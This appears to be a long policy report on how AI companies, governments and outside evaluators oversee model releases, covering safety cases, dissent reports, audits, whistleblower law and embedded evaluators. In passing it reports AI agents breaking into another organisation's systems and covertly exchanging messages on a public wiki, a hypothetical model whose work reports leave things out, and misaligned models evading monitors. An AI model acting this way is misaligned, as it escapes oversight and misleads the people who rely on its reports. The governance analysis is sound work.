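Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small part of two companies with thousands of staff. The article does not give a count for each company, and some of the sources may have been outsiders. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But many of them probably own shares in their employer and would lose money if it stopped releasing models, which makes their warnings somewhat more believable.

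Staff and executives agreed on some of the risks. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. Executives can sincerely want a slower industry and still release the next model because their rivals will. If that is their reason, telling them more about the model would have little effect on their decision.

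### Clearance from Washington

For a few weeks in mid-2026, OpenAI did not fully control the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The White House asked it to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had already seen what the model could do, and Axios' source said they stepped in because its abilities were similar to those of Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

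OpenAI agreed, though Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. According to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s government chaperone*, the government was approving access one customer at a time. The request was formally voluntary, but less than two weeks earlier the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which would have made it hard for OpenAI to refuse.

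Nobody outside the government knew what the model had to do to pass. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the administration did not know either, and predicted that it would refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since by 9 July, two weeks after the Axios report, TechCrunch was asking how officials had decided that the model was safe. But the criticism about standards still applied. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre about the TechCrunch article, describes a lack of transparency in how the government evaluates and approves such models.

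The arrangement became somewhat more regular with Astra. Companies could now volunteer a model for review before release, and officials might have access for up to 30 days. Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed Astra. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it." Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Keeping some tests secret may be justified, because a published list of dangerous abilities could help attackers. Keeping the standard itself secret is harder to justify, because no one can then check whether officials rejected a model for its risks or for some other reason.

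Evidence about GPT-5.6 is fairly limited because the main facts come from one anonymous source and a memo that The Information obtained. Altman's later confirmation of the Astra review is better evidence, but it shows only that a review took place, not how much officials learned from it or whether they could have stopped the release.

### The Pentagon's terms and a strike in Iran

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how a model could be used after release. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop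 using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that label in court.

Amodei defended the two restrictions on different grounds. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was in a good position to know how its models fail. He also argued that mass surveillance conflicts with democratic values, a question on which a model's builders have no special expertise. The Pentagon's argument about who should set limits is therefore stronger against the surveillance restriction than against the weapons restriction. A company may still refuse to sell a product for a purpose it thinks wrong, whatever its expertise.

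The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day. Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

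Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. His answer is plausible, because a military customer would not normally show a supplier how it chose a target, though he might have had legal or commercial reasons to say little.

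If he was right, Anthropic, which best understood how Claude fails, did not know how the military was using it. The officers using it probably knew much less than Anthropic about its failures. Anthropic could forbid a use by contract, but it would have needed the Pentagon's help to find out whether anyone had broken the rule. The Minab strike would not necessarily have broken it, since a human apparently approved the target. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude contributed to the deaths, so the case is evidence only about who could know how the model was used and how it fails.

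### The decisions nobody hears about

Each of these cases became public for a particular reason.

| Case | How outsiders learned of it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI announced it | Whether any staff disagreed |
| ChatGPT | A former director described it 18 months later | Why management did not tell the board |
| GPT-4o update | Users noticed the fault and OpenAI withdrew the update | Who decided, and how strongly the testers objected |
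| Mythos Preview | Anthropic announced it | How any internal critics argued |
| Agent activity in May | A breach at another company led to an investigation | How many similar alerts were harmless |
| GPT-5.6 | An anonymous source and a leaked memo | What standard officials applied |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI announced it | What the Safety Advisory Group recommended |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A newspaper reported it and OpenAI confirmed it | Whether anyone wanted to release it |
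| Doubts among staff | Anonymous sources spoke to a reporter | How many colleagues disagree with them |
| Claude in Iran | Press reports after a war began | Whether Claude had any part in the strike |

Companies readily announce that they have held back a dangerous model, because it makes them look responsible and shows how powerful their technology is. They have less reason to announce that an executive overruled an evaluator and nothing went wrong, so their announcements may make them look more cautious than they are. Leaks may have the opposite effect, because an employee who has just won an argument about safety has little reason to call a reporter. The two biases could partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large either is.

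Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it to exchange messages. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. Outside researchers could find the messages because they were on a public website. If the agents had used a private server, the incident might never have become known.

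Routine decisions leave even less of a public record, because journalists and regulators have little reason to ask about them. An evaluator may persuade a product manager to postpone a minor update for a week, or a chief executive may reject a warning about a model that then works well. Such decisions probably far outnumber the cases in the table, and they would be much better evidence of whether technical advice normally influences releases.

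## Proposals for AI companies: vetoes, written dissent, audit and protected warnings

In most of the reported cases, a worried evaluator could only hope that someone senior would listen. A company can change that without a new law by requiring written answers to objections, giving several leaders the power to stop the work, and hiring auditors to check whether its rules work in practice. Employees who have tried these routes and fear for their jobs also need legal protection, which California began to offer in 2026.

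### A safety case, a dissent report and several vetoes

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, but did not address the concern about monitoring.

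The day before that report, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that would make such an answer harder to give. They cover frontier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the company's software rewards the attempts that succeed. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the steps:

1. The training team writes a safety case. It explains how the team keeps the model from learning bad behaviour, how it confines the model and how it monitors it.
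2. Someone from outside the team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, each high-priority alert has a deadline. If nobody acknowledges it in time, the run pauses automatically.
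5. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

It is unclear how much of this is in force. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. It said the recommendations were being put into effect, but didn't separate the steps that already bound its staff from those it still planned. The technical means of stopping a run exist. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down. The system's existence doesn't show whether a dissent report has ever delayed a run.

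The guidelines also cover training runs, not releases. OpenAI's release rules still leave the decision to the chief executive, so the head of safety could stop the company from training a model but could only advise against releasing it. Starting with training makes sense because OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a model it had never meant to release. But some faults appear only after testers have used a finished model for days, when a veto over training is too late to help.

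The automatic pause is valuable because it stops the run if nobody acts. At the end of the Challenger conference, by contrast, the launch was allowed to go ahead because nobody spoke up. The pause would not have prevented the mistake of 27 June, though, because OpenAI's on-call staff saw that alert and decided to let the test continue. Busy staff may also acknowledge alerts just to keep a run going. The company would need to record what staff did after acknowledging an alert, and someone would need to read the record.

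The dissent report resembles the devil's advocate in the experiments, except that the dissenter is guaranteed a reply. It makes objecting part of somebody's job, so nobody has to volunteer to do it. Its likely weakness is that colleagues take turns as dissenter, so a researcher who criticises another team's run in March may need that team's goodwill when her own run comes up in May. The team can also reply without resolving the objection. An easy improvement would be to let the dissenter state, beneath the reply, whether it answers the objection, so that the leaders see both.

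Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on safety cases at all. He is writing about a scheme in which outside auditors could halt development, but his main argument applies here too. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore fall back on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to continue, and the company will carry on as before, now with their approval. This objection seems right if a safety case is meant as proof. It is less damaging to the dissent report, because showing that an argument has a flaw is much easier than showing that a model is safe. Still, a completed safety case should reassure the leaders less than its length might suggest.

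### Are colleagues independent vetoes?

A chain of vetoes relies on the veto holders making independent mistakes, which the three leaders OpenAI names are unlikely to do. They work for the same chief executive, probably own shares in the same company, face the same launch date and read the same safety case.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. That is a sensible way to make research leaders care about safety, but it also means that the head of research holds one of the vetoes while being responsible for getting the run done.

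The vetoes can still be useful even though the people who hold them share an employer. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week, so its leaders can evidently give up a launch date. The chief scientist and the head of safety may also value their professional reputations more than one product. But a company with three such vetoes should not assume they are three separate checks.

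Each leader could record a decision before hearing the others', so that the most senior one doesn't influence the rest. The board's safety committee could appoint one of the leaders, and only the committee could dismiss that person. That leader could also have a small staff to run different tests. These tests would be the most expensive of the changes, and probably the most helpful.

### Auditors who report to the board

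Vetoes and dissent reports work only if people use them as written. Large companies in other industries employ internal auditors to check whether staff follow such procedures, usually under the three-lines model. The first line is the people who take the risks, who at an AI company are the researchers and product managers. The second line, such as a risk or safety department, oversees them by setting limits and questioning their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

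In this model, the most independent people are furthest from the work, so they also know the least about it. In an AI company, people in the first line have most of the knowledge about capabilities. The second line can be hard to identify, because safety staff often build a safeguard and then judge whether it is good enough. Someone has to check for this overlap, and an auditor can do so with an organisation chart and a few interviews.

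Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose audits at three levels. Governance audits look at who may decide, escalate and override. System audits look at the controls around a model, such as access, logging and incident response. Model audits look at the model's own behaviour and abilities. Ordinary audit skills transfer well to the first two, while the third needs scarce AI specialists. Applied to rules like OpenAI's, the division of labour might look like this:

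| Level | What an ordinary auditor could verify | What needs a model expert |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Whether the team answered the dissent report before the leaders signed, and whether all of them signed before the run began | Whether the answer was technically sound |
| System | Whether staff acknowledged alerts in time, and whether the run really paused when they did not | Whether the monitor would notice a new kind of misbehaviour |
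| Model | Whether staff ran every listed test on the right version and reported every failure | Whether the tests reveal what the model can do |

The middle column includes several failures from other fields. Without knowing anything about rubber, an auditor could have found that Marshall had waived the same launch constraint six times in a row, and one who had never flown an aircraft could have asked whether anyone had told the FAA's manual specialists about the stronger version of MCAS. OpenAI's guidelines would help such an auditor, because they call for tamper-proof records of what models do in training, testing and internal use. They also call for auditors to have enough access to verify a safety case, and for the board's Safety and Security Committee to be able to see it.

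Audits are hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would usually examine about three releases after customers already had them. They suggest varying the frequency of audits by subject, and expect governance audits to stay valid longest because decision rights seldom change. That looks optimistic, since Anthropic revised its scaling policy four times in less than five months after rewriting it in February 2026. Auditors may have to check which version of a rule applied at the time.

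The other difficulty is independence, because an in-house auditor depends on the company for a salary. An outside firm is more independent but creates a larger security risk. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists and gives each of them only the access they need. This could work if the directors, rather than the chief executive, hire and dismiss the chief audit executive. Even then, the auditors would mostly find breaches of procedure. Large banks have had internal audit for decades and have still had scandals, sometimes because everyone followed a bad rule.

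### From the "right to warn" to California's law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers they worried about were legal, and that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that under OpenAI's exit papers, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI had dropped that condition.

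The letter asked companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism of their handling of risk, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. It also asked them to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation, and to support a culture that tolerates open criticism.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made some of these proposals law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects two groups of employees differently.

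| Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A violation of the law, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported critical incident or a failure to follow the company's published framework | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| A "covered" employee, whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
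| Contractors and outside evaluators | No protection under this law | |

A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. It must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. This is the closest thing in American law to a dissent channel for AI companies, although a company can meet the requirement by reporting that it looked into the matter and took no action.

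SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers has large gaps. The danger must be of a listed kind and reach a high threshold for harm from a single incident. LawAI worries that this will discourage employees from reporting, because they can seldom calculate the harm from a new kind of risk. It is also unclear which employees the law covers. A court might include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. The contractors who do much of the industry's adversarial testing lost their protection while the bill was going through the legislature, as an analysis by the California State Assembly records. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a better deterrent, because once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the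 company has to prove that it would have done the same without the report.

Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law places a greater moral responsibility on employees to reveal risks than it places a legal one on companies. That criticism is fair, but if a company publicly claims to have followed its safety framework, an engineer with good reason to believe it did not can now tell the attorney general without having to show that anyone was in danger.

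Protection elsewhere is patchier. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose contracts fall under Californian law. New York and Illinois have also advanced frontier safety legislation, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), so an employee's rights may depend on where she works. A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would let people report security holes and safety failures to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Senators introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026.

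None of these laws clearly covers conversations with outside safety organisations, which have become a normal part of the work. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, and Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the norms for outside contact at the time. They said OpenAI was still developing internal policies during the investigation, and they feared that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

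They were defending their own conduct, and the dispute is about outside contacts and access to an executive's email, not a formal warning. But colleagues can become more careful without knowing who was right. An employee who can't tell which conversations could get her fired will probably have fewer of them, including some that the company would have welcomed. The clear written rules requested in the letter would help whichever account is accurate.

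### A strong impression and no score

Suppose a frontier AI company plans to release a model in ten days. The model does long jobs on customers' computers and reports what it did. One tester has used it for three weeks and has come to distrust its reports on jobs that last most of a day. They seem too tidy to her, but she can't point to a clear falsehood. The model scored 98% on the company's honesty test, but no job in that test lasts longer than an hour. The company has adopted OpenAI's training steps and applies them to releases too. It also employs internal auditors and is subject to SB 53.

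She mentions her doubts in a team chat on the first day. The safety case quotes the 98% but leaves out her doubts. They enter the formal process only if the dissent report's author talks to the testers, which the steps don't require. If he does, he can't do much with "too tidy", but he can write that one experienced tester distrusts the reports on long jobs and that no test covers them, which anyone can check.

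The release team now has to answer the objection. Replying that the model scored 98% would meet the rule without addressing the objection. It would be better to run 30 long jobs and compare the model's reports with the computer logs, which might take two days. If the model leaves out something important in one long job out of ten, 30 jobs have a 96% chance of catching it. If it does so in one job out of 50, the chance is only 45%, so a clean result would show that the fault is not common, but the tester could still be right. The head of safety could withhold approval until the jobs finish. Leaders could still miss the warning if they receive only a summary that lists the objection as resolved, which is roughly what Marshall's director heard on the morning of the Challenger launch.

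An auditor would probably arrive weeks after the release. She could ask for every concern that testers raised in the month before the release, find the chat message and see that the safety case left it out. Management would then have to explain the omission to the board. That could improve the next release, but it would not help customers who already had this one. If the tester had voiced her doubts only over lunch, the auditor would find no record of them.

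The tester could also use the anonymous channel, but it doesn't fit her concern well. To use it, she must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. She believes only that some reports leave things out. Protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter standard than good faith. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law. The tester might be identified quickly if only three people had tested long jobs. Her position would be much stronger if the company's published framework promised honesty tests on long jobs, because she could then report a broken promise. Even so, the first monthly update could come three weeks after the release, and the directors might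 not hear about her report for three months.

All three routes were available to her, yet her warning could easily have played no part in the decision. The company could fix most of this with a small rule. Any tester could register an impression without evidence, along with a test that might confirm it. Before release, the release team would have to run the test or explain in writing why it would not. Most tests would find nothing. If each took two days, the company could reasonably test a few serious doubts per release, but not hundreds, so someone would have to choose which to test and record the reasons.

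### Obstruction, lawsuits and leaks

OpenAI's worry about advisers who filibuster applies even more to people with vetoes. A leader could block a rival's project, or refuse everything because nobody gets blamed for a delay. It would help to require leaders to explain a veto in writing and name the evidence that would change their mind, which in the example would be 30 long jobs. A veto could also lapse after, say, ten days. The dispute should then pass to the directors, because if the release went ahead automatically, its supporters would only have to wait. With those limits, obstruction seems a smaller danger than silence, at least for leaders who share the company's deadline.

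Lawyers may object that a file of written dissent would help anyone who sues the company, because after an accident an objection from one of its own engineers could show that it knew of the danger. This risk is real, and to reduce it a company might tell staff to raise concerns by phone instead of in writing, or send every concern through its lawyers, who would limit who could read it. Either practice would keep the knowledge from the people making the decision.

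But staff write their concerns down anyway. OpenAI's two worried employees sent emails that New York Times reporters later read. That left the company with a record of the warning but not of a good answer, which is probably the worst combination. A reasoned reply would be easier to defend, even if it turned out to be mistaken. SB 53 gives companies another reason to write one. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that publicly calls a model safe will find it harder to claim this exemption if its files contain an unanswered objection. The law also keeps covered employees' reports out of public records requests, so a warning to the attorney general doesn't automatically become public.

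The worry about leaks is harder to dismiss. Suppose each person with access to a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 200 people have access, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18%, and with 2,000 it is 86%. Leaks can also hurt the people who want more caution. Korbak and colleagues wrote that a press leak about model designs that are harder to monitor had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

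Most people who need to weigh a danger don't need its secret details. A director can consider the finding that a model breaks into a common web browser without seeing the code that does it. A dissent writer may need the code, but each run has only one dissent writer. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors access in tiers, for limited periods or inside a secure room from which they can't take copies, and a company could do the same with its own reviewers. The restriction should cover only the dangerous details, not the conclusion, its conditions or any disagreement about it. Groves did nearly the opposite in his July 1945 message to Marshall about radiation.

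## Proposals for outside checks: supervisors, embedded evaluators and disclosure

A company's veto holders and internal auditors ultimately answer to its executives and directors. An outside check needs people who are independent of the company but know enough about its unreleased models to judge how it is handling them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such people into their companies. Other proposals would give outsiders the power to stop work, make companies report on models they have not released, or design a government project so that warnings reach those in charge.

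### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are covertly working against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitors and procedures as on the model, and an outsider who receives only the finished model can't inspect those.

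In an essay that September, Dario Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trained its models. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic has partly kept its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive this access. Six of them work in the company's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can make them remove some sensitive details.

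Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older, stricter terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and they saw only the company's internal Risk Report. Anthropic cut nothing from their review, but it cut most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment, which drew on far more access. Evaluators who see more also have more to leave out, so the larger cuts don't mean the company had become more secretive.

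OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In September it published principles for outside assessors that give the company time to fix a problem before they publish it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations:

- Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to look for models that try to subvert their controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
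- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Each outside team gets the access that it and OpenAI agree its assessment needs, whereas an employee can follow a concern from one project to another. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge, but calls the partners credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

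One of Apollo's terms limits how widely it can share knowledge about capabilities. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of public reports, but it can also keep out impressions that employees have never written down, which are often impossible to establish except through conversation.

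Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't really independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. These ties have not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. The lack of authority is a more serious problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding evaluators may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

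### A supervisor who can stop the work

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluator who works inside a company and has the right to publish is still only an auditor. As far as they could tell in October, no AI company had said who outside the company could stop anything. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to make a difference. They propose a record of decisions, a supervisor and two published figures.

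Staff would write the record before anyone acted on a decision. It would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or reverse it. Someone would add the outcome later. For the grid-balancing model, the record would put the evaluator's finding about frozen sensors beside the name of the chief executive who approved the sale. The supervisor would read everything. The public would see a summary that left out the evaluator's name to protect her. It would name the chief executive if he had overridden her warning. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which incidents staff classed as minor, because these can make a release almost inevitable.

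A named owner may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They therefore propose that reviewers judge how the owner decided rather than the outcome. That is the right standard, but experiments on outcome bias suggest that reviewers would struggle to apply it even if they agreed with it.

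The supervisor would be an independent team inside each company. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person holding the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, and could use it only on a short published list of actions:

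- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment

The model for this is bank supervision, which Amodei had also cited. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his version leaves out what makes supervision work. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can also move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance, and its strongest powers include freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Supervision began without a law, and laws came later. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them.

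They give Credit Suisse as a counterexample. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers, used many of them and expressed concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor at an AI company could hesitate in the same way, especially if stopping a model would cost its owner billions. But the comparison may be too gloomy, because closing a bank is nearly impossible to undo, while a company can restart a training run. OpenAI halted some of its own training for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed. A supervisor who can order short, reversible pauses should find it easier to act than one whose strongest power would destroy the company.

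Bank supervisors can also compare a bank's capital with a required minimum. An AI supervisor would have no equivalent test, because there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to causing a disaster. The two published figures are partly an attempt to supply something measurable. One is how long a company took to get a model from the start of training to being ready for release. The other is how long an independent team with full access took to finish a review whose contents the team had fixed beforehand.

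Suppose a company builds a new model every 110 days, and a single team needs 150 days to review each one. The first review ends 150 days after its model is ready, but the fourth ends 270 days after, when the company has already finished two newer models. The published build and review times would still be 110 and 150 days for every model, so readers would also need to know how much unreviewed work had piled up. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt" and want each company to announce in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step. They warn that companies will manipulate the figures, for instance by starting to count build time late, and that a review can finish on time and still be wrong.

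They don't claim to have shown that any of this works. They collected 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to product recalls, but treat them as principles rather than proof. They write that theories of governance explain the form of the measures but don't show that the measures would succeed. Three of them also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have some interest in its adoption.

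A company could publish its two figures and a summary of its decisions immediately, without anyone's permission. Giving outsiders the power to stop training or release would require a contract, and a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw from it or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think lasting oversight needs a law. They also want the contractual stops to take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that the first to sign doesn't fall behind the others.

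### Reporting on models nobody outside can use

Outsiders who are not embedded in a company depend on what it reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company should disclose about models that do sensitive work inside it, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. It also considers the possible downsides of publishing each kind of information.

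| What to report | What publication could cost | How to limit the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how internal models differ from public ones, scores on research tasks, share of computing power they use | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work | Tell regulators and auditors first; publish later or in rounded figures |
| Usage: which tasks, how long models work without human steering, how many changes to training a human expert reviews | Rivals learn how the company works; the public may be alarmed | Publish a summary; give details to trusted outsiders |
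| Safeguards: what monitors exist, how the company tested them, results of misalignment tests | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the monitors | Publish training methods; share details of monitors only through secure channels |
| Governance: forbidden uses, who has access, planned responses to worrying behaviour | Embarrassment; rivals with better practices may use them as an excuse to relax | Publish a summary; keep some outside reviews confidential |

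Only disclosing details of the safeguards poses a large security risk. The other risks of disclosure are mostly commercial or reputational, and a company's wish to avoid embarrassment is a poor reason to keep a regulator uninformed. Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Reports tied to product launches would miss work that never leads to a product.

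They would start with the gap between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, the company's plans for responding to worrying behaviour, and the share of changes to its training system that a human expert reviews. The last is unusually useful because it shows whether anyone can still know what is going on.

The law already requires some private reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers send regulators quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Under SB 53, a company must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law specifies most of the items in the table, so a developer could submit a quarterly summary that complies without telling regulators how much work its models do on their own.

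Regulators would also have trouble checking what they receive. Charnock and colleagues admit this, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. But a report can give the wrong impression without containing anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders know about the difference only because METR had read the private version, which is a good argument for combining disclosure with embedded evaluators.

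### Keeping warnings moving in a secret government project

Some people expect the US government to take over the most advanced AI development and run it with the secrecy of a weapons programme. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) drew on interviews with experts to design a project in which secrecy would not keep technical warnings from the people in charge the way it did during the war. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether the government should take over.

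Technical staff would have to report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. She borrows the design for emergency reports from CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. An AI version would send the same warning to the president and the project's safety teams at once, so nobody in between could shorten it.

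A faster channel helps only when someone recognises an emergency. Stafford Warren recognised the danger of radiation in July 1945, and his memo would have benefited from such a channel. The OpenAI staff who saw agents communicating in May 2026 apparently did not see why it mattered, so they would have had no reason to send an emergency cable. The regular reports are more likely to catch such signs, provided that staff include oddities they can't explain.

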